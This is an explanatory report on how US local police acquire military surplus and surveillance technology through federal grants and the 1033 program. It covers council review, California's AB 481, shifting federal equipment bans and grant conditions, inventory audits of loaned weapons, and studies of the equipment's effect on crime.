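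Residents can now follow the choices. The San Diego Urban Area Working Group's *Urban Area Working Group (UAWG) Meeting Minutes* (2024) record one request from the public to speak at a November 2024 meeting and list nobody present for 7 of the 19 cities and county seats. The group's *FY26 San Diego UASI Project Proposal Vetting Agenda* (2026) set aside two full weekdays for its advisory group to score and rank projects, with time for public input. Few residents can spend two working days at such a meeting, so reporters and advocacy groups are likely to be its main audience.

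### The argument that grants bypass the council

Crump (2016) named this pattern in *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement*. She studied San Diego's face recognition system, a police drone in Seattle, and a center in Oakland that linked the city's surveillance systems. Seattle's council had approved the drone purchase, but one member recalled learning of it two years later: "We didn't even know we owned drones." Oakland's council spent two minutes reviewing the center.

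She argues that federal grants let local police acquire technology without either level of government having to write rules for it. Washington has no formal control over local police, but it can pay them to acquire what suits federal priorities, above all counter-terrorism. The police apply for the money, and the council sees the amount, often for a purpose that is hard to object to. The federal agency is funding security, and the council thinks it is accepting a grant, so neither has to set rules for how the technology is used. Police can use the same tool on ordinary crime the next day. Residents eventually notice an armored truck, but most surveillance stays out of sight, so public objection may come years later or never.

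The Supreme Court bars the federal government from ordering state and local officials to carry out its programs, but lets it offer them money with conditions. One of its reasons is that voters can then see who is responsible, because their own officials chose to accept. Crump also challenges this reasoning. In the cases she studied, the officials did not understand what they had accepted, so voters could hardly hold them responsible for it.

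*Democratic Policing* (2015), by the law professors Barry Friedman and Maria Ponomarenko, argues more broadly that policing should follow the same democratic process as the rest of government. Other agencies usually need legislative authorization and public rules before they act, whereas courts judge police methods mostly after the fact. On that view, a grant is one of several ways a department can acquire a new power that no elected official has debated.

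The Federation of American Scientists' *Democratizing Police Adoption of Surveillance Technology* (2021) states that the federal government does not require police who receive its money to tell local elected officials what surveillance technology they are acquiring. JAG's 30-day review is a partial exception, but a council can review an application for "technology improvement" without learning which product the police want.

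Defenders of the programs can reply that elected officials accept this money every year and are free to read the attachments or refuse, as some do. The ACLU's *Federal Funding of Local Surveillance* (2024) reports that the board of supervisors in Pima County, Arizona, turned down Operation Stonegarden money after federal officials would not let it spend some of the grant on humanitarian aid for migrants. Rockland, Maine, and Jefferson County, New York, also refused grants, citing weak oversight and inflexible terms. These refusals show that councils can say no, but Crump's complaint is about councils that were never told what they were voting on.

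Departments also defend the 1033 program by saying, in general, that they could not otherwise afford the equipment it gives them. But requiring a public vote should not keep a county on a flood plain from getting a high-water truck, since its council would have good reason to approve one. The vote matters more for equipment whose value residents would dispute.

Delay is the most practical objection to requiring a council vote. According to Missouri's account of the 1033 schedule, police have 14 days to request most items, and they compete with other departments and the military. A department could easily lose a generator or a set of tents while waiting for a council that meets twice a month. The schedule leaves more time for the equipment that worries people most. Armored vehicles require a separate application before they become available to a department, and the military offers aircraft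 and small arms outside the ordinary online system. Councils could vote on those in advance and let the police chief decide on items like tents.

Agencies can also avoid a council vote without federal money. Chula Vista's police bought extra license plate readers in 2017 without a vote because the price fell below the level at which the council had to approve a purchase. In New Orleans, the data company Palantir donated its software. As with a free truck, the city spent nothing, so the deal never triggered the council debate that a purchase would have required, according to Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government*.

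### Where the law requires a vote

California closed that gap for military equipment with Assembly Bill 481, which took effect in January 2022. The type of equipment triggers the review, regardless of its price or who paid for it. Before an agency may seek funds for, acquire or use military equipment, its governing body must adopt a use policy by ordinance at a public meeting. For a sheriff, the governing body is the county board of supervisors, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety. The police must publish the draft policy 30 days before the hearing, as the City of San Diego's *Assembly Bill (AB) 481* explains. The law also requires approval for equipment an agency already owned, and it covers school, transit and park police as well as cities and counties, according to the ACLU of Northern California and AFSC's *AB 481 Requirements and Implementation Regarding Military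 Equipment* (2025).

The law also requires approval to be renewed, and this requirement goes furthest beyond the federal rule. Each year the agency reports on its equipment, and the governing body decides whether each item has met the law's standards. If an item has not, the body must either refuse to renew the authorization or change the policy to fix the problem, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill.

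Compliance has been patchy. The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organization that campaigns against police militarization, checked what agencies had posted by April 2026. It found no military equipment reports from the sheriffs of Colusa, Del Norte, Fresno, Humboldt, Lassen and Riverside counties, among others (AFSC 2026). AFSC also says that dozens of sheriffs left thousands of assault rifles out of their reports. The group has an interest in finding violations, but anyone can check whether a report is on a sheriff's website.

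Even a large department with ample staff has fallen short. An audit by the Los Angeles City Controller found that the city's police did not effectively track equipment such as grenades and tear gas, or detail when, why and how officers had used military equipment. A council can hardly judge whether an item met the standards without that information. These findings cover only paperwork. A better measure of whether the votes affect what police own would be how often a governing body has refused an item or changed a policy, which the findings do not show.

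Some cities have passed similar ordinances for surveillance technology, and some requests have failed under them. In Somerville, Massachusetts, police had to submit impact reports to the city council before deploying license plate readers and BriefCam, software for searching video. Council members objected, and the police withdrew both requests, according to Restore the Fourth's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*. A tally of council votes would miss both cases, so a low number of formal rejections would not prove that review has no effect. Such a tally would also miss any ideas police dropped before filing a request.

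The timing of a refusal affects its cost. Somerville's refusal came before its police had deployed anything. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Oakland residents learned of the surveillance center only after the city had started building it, and millions of federal dollars had already been spent by the time protests led the council to drastically cut back the project.

Elected officials have also started refusing surveillance contracts in greater numbers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes license plate readers, counted at least 23 jurisdictions that ended or rejected programs using readers from the company Flock Safety between February and December 2025 (*Procurement Power*, 2025). The count does not separate places with surveillance ordinances from those that simply canceled a contract, and it omits places that signed or renewed one.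 It shows that councils will reject police technology when they know about it and their constituents object.

An ordinance can also fail to cover equipment that the police use but do not own. According to Restore the Fourth, after San Francisco passed one, its police worked with private businesses to watch Black Lives Matter protests through the businesses' surveillance systems, without asking the Board of Supervisors. Activists later won a resolution requiring certain business districts to disclose their surveillance technology and the police to seek approval before using it.

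## Setting conditions on use

A California county board can refuse to let its sheriff use an armored truck, while a federal agency can only decide what to give the sheriff and on what terms. The agency can ban an item, require a certificate that the department has suitable policies and training, withhold money until someone reviews those policies, or make a legal power depend on training. It can also attach terms that have little to do with the equipment. Federal agencies have tried all of these since 2015, and some terms lasted much longer than others.

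### Bans, recalls and reversals

Between 2015 and 2025, presidents issued five executive orders that changed the rules on police equipment, and Congress amended the 1033 statute twice. The counts of recalled items come from the Defense Logistics Agency.

| Date | Measure | Main effect | Items recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Executive Order 13688 (Obama) | Led to government-wide lists of prohibited and controlled equipment | 126 tracked armored vehicles, 138 grenade launchers, 1,623 bayonets |
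| November 2015 | Defense act for fiscal 2016 | Required yearly certificates on use policies and training | None |
| August 2017 | Executive Order 13809 (Trump) | Revoked the 2015 order and its lists | None |
| January 2021 | Defense act for fiscal 2021 | Banned four kinds of item by statute | 63 bayonets |
| May 2022 | Executive Order 14074 (Biden) | Restored the 2015 recommendations and added to them | 240 suppressors |
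| January 2025 | Executive Order 14148 (Trump) | Revoked the 2022 order | None |
| April 2025 | Executive Order 14288 (Trump) | Ordered an increase in surplus for local police | None |

Obama's order *Federal Support for Local Law Enforcement Equipment Acquisition* (White House, 2015) set up the Law Enforcement Equipment Working Group, which spent 120 days sorting equipment into a prohibited list and a controlled list. The prohibited list included tracked armored vehicles, grenade launchers, bayonets, firearms and ammunition of .50 caliber or more, vehicles and aircraft with weapons installed, and some camouflage uniforms. The controlled list included wheeled armored vehicles, specialized firearms, explosives and riot gear.

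A department that wanted a controlled item had to explain in detail why it needed one and whether it already had something similar. It had to certify its policies and training, show that its governing body had approved, and disclose civil rights violations. It had to keep records when it used the item in a significant incident. These conditions did not apply to equipment a department bought with its own money, or to equipment used only by officers working on a federal task force.

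The group weighed the police's need for each item against the damage to public trust if they misused it. Bayonets and grenade launchers were easy cases, since a utility knife does the ordinary work of a bayonet and other devices can launch tear gas. The decision to bar tracked armored vehicles but allow wheeled ones is harder to defend. The Justice Department explained that armored vehicles can protect officers and civilians, but that the tracked ones were designed specifically for the military and their appearance could undermine trust. Mine-resistant trucks were also designed for war, but they stayed available because they have wheels.

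Departments had returned all the prohibited items by April 1, 2016. The Defense Department could recall them that quickly because it still owned them and had a list of who held them. The recall also covered only 1,887 items, less than half a percent of the number of controlled items GAO counted in transfers from 2013 to 2015 alone. The grenade launchers were single-shot models from the Vietnam era. The military had stopped issuing them in 1999, so some departments had kept theirs for more than 15 years.

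DLA says only three of the prohibited types had ever gone to police through the program, because Defense Department policy already barred the others. It also says many of the group's recommendations restate existing rules. Because DLA runs the program, it has reason to play down the need for outside limits, but its counts are consistent with that account. The order made more difference to grants, since departments could still buy bayonets under some federal grants in 2015.

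In August 2017 the White House (2017) revoked Obama's order and directed agencies to stop following the group's recommendations. Police Chief Magazine's *U.S. President Trump Issues Order Restoring Unrestricted Law Enforcement Access* reported that the change also ended the conditions on equipment bought with Justice Department and DHS grants. The Defense Department made tracked armored vehicles and bayonets available again, but did not resume issuing grenade launchers because its own 1999 decision still stood.

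By then Congress had put part of Obama's system into the U.S. Code, where a president cannot revoke it by order. That part includes the yearly certificates on use protocols and staff training. Since 2021 the training has had to cover constitutional rights and de-escalation.

The 2021 act also barred the Defense Department from giving state, local and tribal police bayonets, drones that carry weapons, armed tracked combat vehicles, and all grenades except stun and flash-bang grenades. That list is narrower than Obama's. It leaves out tracked vehicles without weapons, grenade launchers and .50-caliber rifles, and it does not apply to federal recipients. LESO found 63 bayonets at five agencies and recalled them. If the 2016 recall was as complete as DLA reports, these agencies got their bayonets after the 2017 reversal.

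Biden's order, *EO 14074*, went further than Obama's in some respects. It required departments to agree to return controlled property if the Justice Department or a court found a pattern or practice of civil rights violations. None of the other orders linked keeping equipment so clearly to treating residents lawfully. The order also prohibited suppressors, which reduce the noise of a gunshot, and restricted vehicles that have no commercial use.

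Its effect on DHS grants was modest. *Prohibited and Controlled Equipment*, a table of the changes for fiscal 2023, lists 17 types of equipment and marks 11 of them as already prohibited. Four of the other six came with exceptions. A department could still buy an armored vehicle if it certified in writing that it would use the vehicle exclusively for disasters, active shooters, rescues or anti-terrorism work. The Homeland Security Grant Program exists to fund anti-terrorism work, so most applicants could sign without changing their plans. The exclusive-use requirement would have kept the vehicle out of drug raids if someone checked how it was used.

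President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. On February 5, DLA notified the states and changed its ordering system. Suppressors came off the prohibited list, and the restrictions on vehicles and on long-range acoustic devices, which can project painfully loud sound, ended.

Trump's April 2025 order, *Strengthening and Unleashing America's Law Enforcement* (White House, 2025), gave the attorney general and the defense secretary 90 days to increase the supply of excess military assets to local police. In *Trump's Vision for Policing Comes into Focus*, Lopez (2025) calls the administration's approach militarized and unaccountable but argues that nothing in the order takes effect by itself. The supply depends on what the military no longer needs, which the order does not change. Transfers in fiscal 2025 were worth about a sixth as much as in 2014, though the order came nearly seven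 months into fiscal 2025.

Federal agencies can relax the terms of grants without a presidential order. Police1's *FY 2026 JAG Local Formula Grant opens with updated equipment guidance* (2026) reports that the new rules on prohibited equipment are less restrictive and replace the earlier ones even for awards still open. A department that accepted a grant under the stricter rules can now spend what remains under the looser ones. Departments still need the Bureau of Justice Assistance's express approval before buying drones.

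### Money that waits for a policy

A certificate asks a department to vouch for itself. The Justice Department tried something stricter in 2015, when it began paying for police body cameras. White, Flippin and Katz (2018), in *Key Trends in Body-Worn Camera Policy and Practice*, describe the process:

1. The department received 10 percent of its grant at once.
2. It drafted a camera policy with advisers whom the Justice Department paid for.
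3. The advisers scored the policy. To pass, it had to address all 17 mandatory items and score 80 percent overall.
4. The Bureau of Justice Assistance approved the scorecard and released the other 90 percent.

For a department with a $200,000 grant, $180,000 depended on the review. The program paid for more than 52,000 cameras in its first three years.

The scorecard rated only whether a policy covered each subject, not what the policy said about it. For example, it required guidance on whether officers should tell people that a camera is recording. A policy could pass by requiring officers to tell people, by recommending it, or by stating that they did not have to. The bureau reasoned that each department should settle the content with local groups.

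White and colleagues compared 212 approved policies and found that they differed. Between 13 and 25 percent, depending on the year, required officers to tell people about the camera, about 40 percent recommended it, and most of the rest stated that officers need not. Nearly all departments let officers watch their own recordings before writing routine reports. After a police shooting or similar incident, fewer than one in ten required officers to give a statement before watching the video. About 70 percent of the policies from the second and third years did not mention public demonstrations, although protests are where many residents would most want a record.

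Half of the first group of departments let supervisors check recordings for compliance with the policy, compared with 93 percent of the next two groups. Officers also gained discretion, as the share of policies that let them turn the camera off in specified circumstances rose from 67 percent to almost all. A later edition of *Key Trends in Body-Worn Camera Policy and Practice* extended the analysis to 304 policies.

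These figures cannot show how much the review changed, because White and colleagues had no comparison group of departments that wrote policies without it. They also used what they call a convenience sample, and they worked at one of the organizations that ran the review. The holdback clearly got departments to write something on every mandatory subject, but a comparison of documents cannot show whether officers then recorded more encounters or used less force.

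Agencies also change their policies after they receive the money. White, Navarrete and colleagues, in *Drivers of Change in BWC Policy*, compared the original policies of 160 funded agencies with the versions in force in September 2023. Of these agencies, 130 had made a total of 957 changes. Stricter wording made up 42 percent of the changes and deletions made up 36 percent. A deletion might loosen a rule or just remove a passage about an old camera model, so these figures do not show whether the policies became stricter or looser overall. Departments mostly cited new technology and experience, which are good reasons to revise a policy. Such revisions are also a reason to review policies more than once, because a department has less to lose by weakening a rule once it has the money.

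The program is now smaller and calls for less outside help with camera policies. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *BJA FY25 Body-Worn Camera Policy and Implementation Program* (2025) offered $22.8 million and called for each department to develop or finalize its policy with an adviser. The next year's notice, *BJA FY 2026 Body-Worn Camera Policy and Implementation Program* (2026), offered $13.2 million, and the only policy-related item among its required deliverables is a copy of the final policy.

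### A legal power that depends on training

Police need legal permission as well as equipment to stop a dangerous drone. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so bringing one down can be a serious crime, and intercepting its control signal can violate wiretapping law. Until late 2025, only a few federal departments had an exemption.

Congress extended the exemption to state and local agencies in the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defense act for fiscal 2026. Police may now track a drone that poses a credible threat and, if necessary, jam it, take control of it or bring it down. Officers must first complete federal training, which the FBI provides at a center in Huntsville, Alabama. They may use only equipment on a list approved by federal agencies.

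The money comes separately, from the $500 million for drone defense in the 2025 budget law. At the end of 2025, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of DHS that manages preparedness grants, awarded the first $250 million to the 11 states that would host World Cup matches and to the Washington area. The recipients had less than six months to buy equipment and train officers before the first match in June 2026. FEMA planned to distribute the other $250 million in fiscal 2027, with all states eligible.

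This arrangement gives the federal government more control than a condition on a grant does. A city that buys a jammer with its own money still cannot lawfully use it until its officers have trained, whereas the 2015 lists never covered equipment that cities bought themselves. The training requirement also fits the danger, since a jammed drone can fall on a crowd and a jammer can disrupt other radio signals nearby. The drawback is delay, because police everywhere must qualify through one federal program.

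### Immigration terms on police grants

The body camera notices of 2025 and 2026 also contain terms that serve a different federal aim. State and local applicants must submit a certificate about 8 U.S.C. 1373, which bars governments from restricting the sharing of information about citizenship or immigration status with federal authorities. The government's chief executive or another senior official must sign it under penalty of perjury. The bureau rejects state and local applications without the certificate. Tribes and educational organizations are exempt.

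The notices go further than Section 1373, which concerns sharing information and lets a city comply while declining to help with arrests. The notices also favor jurisdictions that let immigration agents into their jails and tell them when a particular prisoner will be released. They rule out funding for any activity that impedes immigration enforcement. The 2026 notice adds a preference for agencies that hold or commit to a 287(g) agreement, or that take part in a Homeland Security Task Force. With only 16 awards planned nationwide, this preference could easily determine which agencies get cameras.

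Supporters argue that the federal government should not have to subsidize places that obstruct its laws, and that picking someone up at a jail is safer than arresting them on the street. A city that dislikes the terms can decline the money. Opponents reply that immigrants stop reporting crimes when they see local police as immigration agents, and that voters should decide how their own police spend their time. They also object that the terms are unrelated to the grant's purpose. A police department can lose its chance at a grant for cameras because of a city council ordinance it has no power to repeal.

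In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of some highway money from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol. Under the test from that case, conditions on federal money must be clear, relate to the federal interest in the program and not require anything unconstitutional. They also cannot pressure states so heavily that the states have no real choice. Congress controls spending, so a federal agency needs authority from Congress to add its own terms.

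That last limit decided most of the earlier cases. In 2017 the Justice Department added immigration terms to Byrne JAG, covering section 1373, access to jails and notice of releases. Four federal appeals courts ruled against the department, mainly because Congress had not authorized it to add such terms to a formula grant. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the terms in 2020. The Biden administration then abandoned them, and the Supreme Court never resolved the conflict.

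Federal agencies have more room to set conditions on competitive grants. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed the Justice Department to give extra points to cities that chose to focus on illegal immigration in their applications for police hiring grants. Cities could still apply without that focus. The body camera program's preference for 287(g) partners resembles those extra points, while the compulsory certificate is closer to the terms that courts struck down in JAG.

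DHS added similar terms to its own grants in 2025, including grants for disaster relief, and a group of states sued. That September, William Smith, a federal judge in Rhode Island, ruled for the states. He found the terms arbitrary, too vague for states to know what they were agreeing to, and unrelated to the purposes of many of the grants. Disaster relief is the clearest example, since a county's need for help after a flood has nothing to do with its policy on jail visits.

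### What made a condition last

Obama's prohibited list lasted 27 months, and Biden's order lasted 32. The certificates that Congress wrote into the 1033 statute have stayed in force through three changes of president. The restriction on grenade launchers is older than any of these, but it is only a Defense Department decision, which the department could reverse without a vote in Congress. It has lasted because nobody with authority over the program has wanted to reverse it.

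The permanent rules are not the easiest to enforce. The 1033 statute sets no penalty of its own for a false certificate, such as one about how police use armored vehicles, and the obvious sanction is to stop further transfers. By contrast, a mayor signs the certificate about a city's immigration rules under penalty of perjury.

Recalls worked because the Defense Department owned the items. The threat of a recall is weaker for equipment bought with a grant, where the ownership rules changed in 2025 and 2026. A holdback gives the federal agency leverage only until it releases the money. The counter-drone law avoids both problems because an untrained officer has no right to use the equipment, no matter who owns it or whether the grant has ended.

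The conditions most closely tied to the risk were the training requirement for counter-drone officers and Biden's rule that departments return their equipment if they were found to have violated civil rights. Biden's rule was in force for less than three years.

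## Tracking equipment after the transfer

The Defense Department lends controlled 1033 property to agencies, so they have to account for it after delivery. In March 2026 the department began giving up ownership of small arms, the category it had watched most closely.

### How custody works for a loaned item

Under the agreement that the Missouri Department of Public Safety signs with each police department, title to controlled property stays with the Defense Department "in perpetuity." A loaned rifle then goes through these checks:

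1. The police department enters the rifle in the federal property system within 30 days, and the officer who receives it signs a custody receipt.
2. The department counts its loaned equipment once a year and certifies the result, and the state certifies a complete inventory.
3. The state coordinator reviews at least 8 percent of the state's recipient agencies each year.
4. LESO staff visit the state every other year and count equipment at selected agencies.

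The Defense Logistics Agency describes the last three as its main ways of enforcing the program's rules. A department may not sell a loaned item, and it needs approval to lend one to another agency or strip a vehicle for parts. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Small Arms Transfer Instructions* (2023) require LESO to approve the paperwork before a weapon moves to another department. LESO can recall any loaned item at any time.

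LESO has three penalties for departments and states that break the rules. Restriction cuts off one kind of item or all controlled property, and suspension cuts off everything new. Termination ends participation and requires the department to return its controlled property at local expense. LESO also commonly restricts departments that are under a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement with the Justice Department over civil rights violations.

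### What auditors found

On May 22, 2012, the Law Enforcement Support Office stopped shipping weapons until it had reconciled the weapon inventories of every participating state. The pause suggests that the yearly counts had not been enough. GAO's undercover test showed that errors can also start at the warehouse.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of Excess Property Issued Through the Department of Defense* (2020) is the most detailed look at what happens after delivery. In May 2020, 6,519 agencies held 573,343 items that LESO still tracked, including 75,227 firearms, 1,105 mine-resistant trucks and 391 aircraft. LESO ran the whole program with 25 staff. The auditors examined 15 agencies in Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

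The federal property system accurately recorded what the 15 agencies had received, but the yearly counts were less reliable. Three agencies could not find items they had certified as present two months earlier. Officials at two others said they did not physically inspect non-controlled items that were still listed in federal records.

LESO's own visits are a stronger check because its staff see the equipment themselves, but they reach few agencies. LESO aimed to count at least 20 percent of each state's loaned firearms, and it chose agencies that had many of them. In its latest reviews, it met or came close to that target by visiting 28 of 246 agencies in Tennessee, 16 of 277 in Michigan and 11 of 486 in Ohio. It visited 710 agencies nationwide in fiscal 2019. At that rate, visiting all 6,519 would take about nine years, even with no repeat visits. LESO had never reviewed eight of the 15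 agencies in the audit.

Departments get 60 days' notice of a visit and, later, a list of the items they must produce. The notice does little to help a department that has lost a rifle, because the department cannot easily find another with the same serial number. But an announced count shows little about how officers normally store or use the equipment, and the reviewers did not ask whether it was available for use.

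At 14 of the 15 agencies, the auditors found property that did not support police work. The 18-member police force in Selmer, Tennessee, had received more than 530 wrenches. It also had 30 generators that were no longer available for use, some because nobody had maintained them. An official there estimated that about 80 percent of the department's surplus property had gone unused, and said he had requested extra because it was free. Thetford Township, Michigan, which had three officers and no dog unit, requested a kennel for police dogs, and the state coordinator approved the request.

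LESO did not always know which departments had too many weapons. Meigs County, Tennessee, had 25 M16 rifles for 18 officers, and Massillon, Ohio, had 49 for 44. LESO ran its report on excess holdings only when an agency requested or transferred something, so a department that lost officers but made no requests or transfers could go unnoticed. LESO has since loosened the limits. The Missouri agreement allows a force of 26 to 100 officers five extra weapons of each type, which would make Massillon's rifles acceptable but still leave Meigs County with too many.

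In February 2026 LESO requested a better way to research past allocations, because poor visibility into transfers created a risk of over-allocation. The request, recorded in the change log for the military's property accounting software as *Property Allocation Research* (DPAS, 2026), cites the inspector general's audit, which had recommended tighter enforcement of the limits more than five years earlier.

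DLA objected that the 15 agencies did not represent the thousands in the program. That is fair, because the auditors deliberately chose agencies with a lot of property, and some with known problems, so 14 out of 15 is not a national rate. DLA also said its own reviews found the vast majority of agencies in compliance. That objection is weaker, because the auditors found problems at six agencies that LESO had recently reviewed.

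DLA also argued that it lacks the law enforcement expertise to judge what police need, and that this is the state coordinators' job. Ohio's coordinator told the auditors that he rarely denied a request. In their evaluation for RAND, Davenport and colleagues offered the option of moving approval and oversight of controlled equipment to the Justice Department, which is better placed to assess the program's effect on policing. They found that LESO reuses excess property efficiently, but that efficiency doesn't show whether agencies need the equipment.

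LESO has seldom used its penalties. Between fiscal 2017 and 2020 it restricted three states and 79 agencies, a little over 1 percent of the agencies holding tracked property in 2020, for reasons including missing weapons, theft and abuse. It also suspended one state for breaking its agreement. The low rate could mean that most departments look after their weapons, or that LESO visits few of them. Thetford Township was under suspension in November 2019 although LESO had never reviewed it, so its problems came to light some other way.

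The public cannot easily check these figures. LESO's data page covers property, shipments and ammunition, but not penalties. Musgrave (2014) filed a Freedom of Information Act request, *1033 suspension and reinstatement list and/or notification letters*, asking DLA for a list of suspended agencies, and had to write again because DLA had not formally acknowledged it.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

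After President Trump ordered an increase in surplus for local police, DLA proposed seven policy changes. *Removing roadblocks* (Joy, 2026), an article in DLA's own magazine, describes three that have taken effect.

The military still has first claim on surplus items, but since August 2025 police have chosen from what it declines before the other special programs, including those for firefighters, schools that want computers, and the Civil Air Patrol. DLA reports a significant increase in the share of police requests that succeed. When another program wants the same item, a successful police request means that program does not get it.

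Since October 2025, departments have taken ownership of non-controlled goods immediately, except for certain Humvee models. Before that they waited a year, which caused some waste. Police in Madisonville, Tennessee, kept new items in storage for the year because an official feared losing them while the department was still accountable for them.

The one-year wait also discouraged departments from ordering things to sell. Police in Lawrenceburg, Tennessee, held items for the required year and then sold them, raising $43,324 in about five months of 2019. Police in Loretto, Tennessee, joined the program partly because they had heard about these sales. Defense Department rules forbid acquiring surplus to sell it, but a department can now sell an item as soon as state and local law allows, so LESO no longer has a year to catch violations before the sale.

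In March 2026 DLA gave the sheriff's office in Alpena County, Michigan, ownership of two small arms, the first it had fully transferred to a non-federal agency. Police in Clawson, Michigan, received ownership of 17 more in April. Michigan is the test case for a wider policy. Recipient agencies hold about 40,000 small arms from the program.

The Alpena office's experience shows why departments dislike the old system. The 2020 audit found that the office had 30 M16s for 16 officers. It had already reported the surplus and asked to return the extra rifles, but seven months after that request, the transfer was still in progress.

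Larry Goerge, Michigan's state coordinator, calls ownership "a huge benefit" because departments can treat the weapons like any others they own. If officers modify or damage one, the department no longer has to report it. Brienne Hallifax, who heads LESO, hopes the policy changes will let her staff spend less time checking inventories and more time on training and on helping departments use the system.

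More training is justified. Twenty state coordinators missed the 2019 training conference, and eight of the 15 audited agencies had ordered something by mistake because the description was too vague. *36 states attend LESO seminar in Battle Creek* (Joy, 2026) quotes an Arkansas official who had taken on the program only a few weeks earlier.

It is harder to judge whether LESO should count fewer weapons to make time for training. The firearms tracked in 2020 had an original acquisition value of $26.9 million, or about $358 each, and made up 1.5 percent of the value of all tracked property. LESO planned its visits around them, so counting fewer could free a lot of staff time. But it planned them that way because of the harm a stolen rifle can do, which the rifle's price does not reflect.

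Title transfers will also make the totals harder to interpret. The program now has 40,000 small arms, far fewer than the 75,227 firearms it had in May 2020, and 19 title transfers cannot explain the difference. If departments again shed one weapon in five over five years, that would account for less than half of it. The two figures may not cover the same agencies or types of weapon. DLA should reconcile them before title transfers remove large numbers of weapons from the inventory.

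### What survives for a weapon the department owns

Some controls depend on who owns the weapon, and others on the type of weapon. An M16 can fire automatically, so federal law treats it as a machine gun and requires its owner to register it with the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), while an ordinary pistol needs no federal registration.

| Control | Any weapon on loan | M16 the department owns | Pistol the department owns |
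|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly certified count | Yes | No | No |
| LESO and state reviews | Yes | No | No |
| Report of damage or modification to LESO | Yes | No | No |
| Report of loss or theft | To LESO | To ATF | Under state or local rules, if any |
| Approval before it changes hands | LESO, plus ATF for an M16 | ATF | Under state or local rules, if any |
| Recall | Yes | No | No |
| Listing in LESO's public file | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
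| Ban on future transfers to the department | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Goerge confirms that the duty to report damage or modification ends. Other oversight ends because of how LESO treats property it no longer owns. Under the Missouri agreement, the yearly count and LESO's reviews no longer cover a non-controlled item once it leaves the inventory. LESO's public data page, updated with holdings through June 2026, still says that controlled property always stays on the books.

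ATF registration helps keep surplus M16s off the civilian market, because a police department that registers one can generally transfer it only to another government agency. However, ATF inspects gun dealers but not police armories, so no federal official routinely checks that the rifle is still there. Residents cannot request the registry records either, because federal law treats them as confidential tax information.

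Williams (2026) reports in *Justice Department eases federal registration requirements for silencers, short-barreled rifles* that the department will stop broadly enforcing the same registration law for suppressors, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, and certain other guns. A separate 1986 ban keeps private citizens from owning newly made machine guns, so the M16s probably still have to be registered. If a police department came to own a suppressor, which LESO may now issue again, federal control over it would be much weaker.

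A department that owns its weapons also has less to lose by ignoring federal rules. LESO can still refuse it new equipment, but that matters little if the department wants no more. A future president who banned a type of weapon could stop new transfers but could not recall weapons that departments already own. LESO can stop transferring titles at any time, but it cannot reverse completed title transfers.

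### Equipment bought with a grant

A city that buys an armored truck with homeland security money owns it from the start. It follows the Uniform Guidance, the government-wide rules for federal grants, rather than a loan agreement. Under the 2024 revision, a local agency must record the serial number, location, use and condition of each item that cost at least $10,000, or at least the agency's own accounting threshold if that is lower. It must count these items at least once every two years. If it no longer needs an item that is still worth more than $10,000, the federal agency that funded the purchase can claim a share of the value. State agencies follow their own state's property rules instead.

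The threshold leaves out a lot of police equipment. A $3,000 radio or an $8,000 drone usually counts as a supply, so the two-year count does not cover it. LESO tracks even a $358 rifle by serial number for as long as the loan lasts.

The main outside check is the single audit, so called because one audit covers all of a recipient's federal money. Under the same revision, a city needs one in any year it spends at least $1 million in federal funds, a threshold a small town may never reach. The auditor concentrates on the largest and riskiest grants, so a city's homeland security purchases may go years without being checked. State officials also monitor local recipients, often through desk reviews, in which they read reports and receipts without visiting.

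The federal government deals directly with very few of the equipment's owners. FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2025) anticipated 56 awards, all to state and territorial agencies. Those agencies had to pass at least 80 percent of their State Homeland Security Program and UASI money to local or tribal governments. The notice encouraged states to limit the information they collect from local applicants to what they need for legal, financial or oversight purposes.

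An armored truck bought with a grant is harder to find than a loaned one, but an auditor who traces it to a city can ask for the city's property record. If the city has kept that record up to date, it should describe the truck's use and condition, which is more than LESO's file on a loaned truck contains. For both kinds of truck, the auditor relies mostly on the recipient's own count.

Neither system covers a surplus pistol that now belongs to a police department, because LESO no longer has to track it and no grant paid for it. The older quarterly files may be the only public federal record of where it went, so saving copies now would help anyone who expects to trace these weapons.

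## Measuring the effect on crime

Researchers have used the 1033 inventories to test whether surplus equipment reduces crime. Two papers published in 2017 concluded that it does, and the Justice Department cited them when President Trump lifted the Obama limits that August. Researchers with better records could not reproduce the finding. An economist who also worked with individual departments then found a much larger reduction than the 2017 papers did.

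### Why a simple comparison fails

Police departments decide whether to request equipment, so those that hold a lot of it differ from those that hold little. If a chief requests rifles because robberies are rising, a comparison would show rifles and robberies going up together, even if the rifles helped. A comparison can also overstate the benefit of equipment. An energetic chief may both seek out surplus and run good patrols, and the surplus would be credited with the effect of the patrols.

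Comparing each place with itself over time controls for anything that stays constant, such as a county's geography, but not for a sudden rise in robberies that prompts a request. Ramey and Steidley found that departments with more violent crime were more likely to take part, which suggests that this is a real problem.

Bove and Gavrilova (2017), in *Police officer on the frontline or a soldier?*, found almost no association across counties between the crime rate and the value of equipment per resident. An ordinary regression also gave an effect indistinguishable from zero. The equipment may have no effect on crime, or it may reduce crime while rising crime leads agencies to request more of it, so that the two tendencies cancel out in the raw figures.

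### How distance can help

Economists deal with this problem by looking for an instrumental variable, something that changes how much equipment a department gets but doesn't affect crime in any other way. The main candidate is the department's distance from the sites where surplus equipment is stored. A surplus truck is free, but the department has to pay to haul it home, which costs less when the site is nearby.

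Suppose 100 departments are close to a storage site and 100 similar ones are far away. When a wave of surplus arrives, the close departments take $50,000 worth each on average and the distant ones $30,000. Over the next two years, crime falls by 40 per 100,000 residents in the close group and by 30 in the distant group. If distance affects crime only through the equipment, the extra $20,000 produced the extra fall of 10:

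effect = difference in crime change ÷ difference in equipment = −10 ÷ $20,000

The estimate is 5 fewer crimes per 100,000 residents for every $10,000 of equipment. Police chiefs' reasons for wanting equipment do not distort it, because no chief chose where the storage site was.

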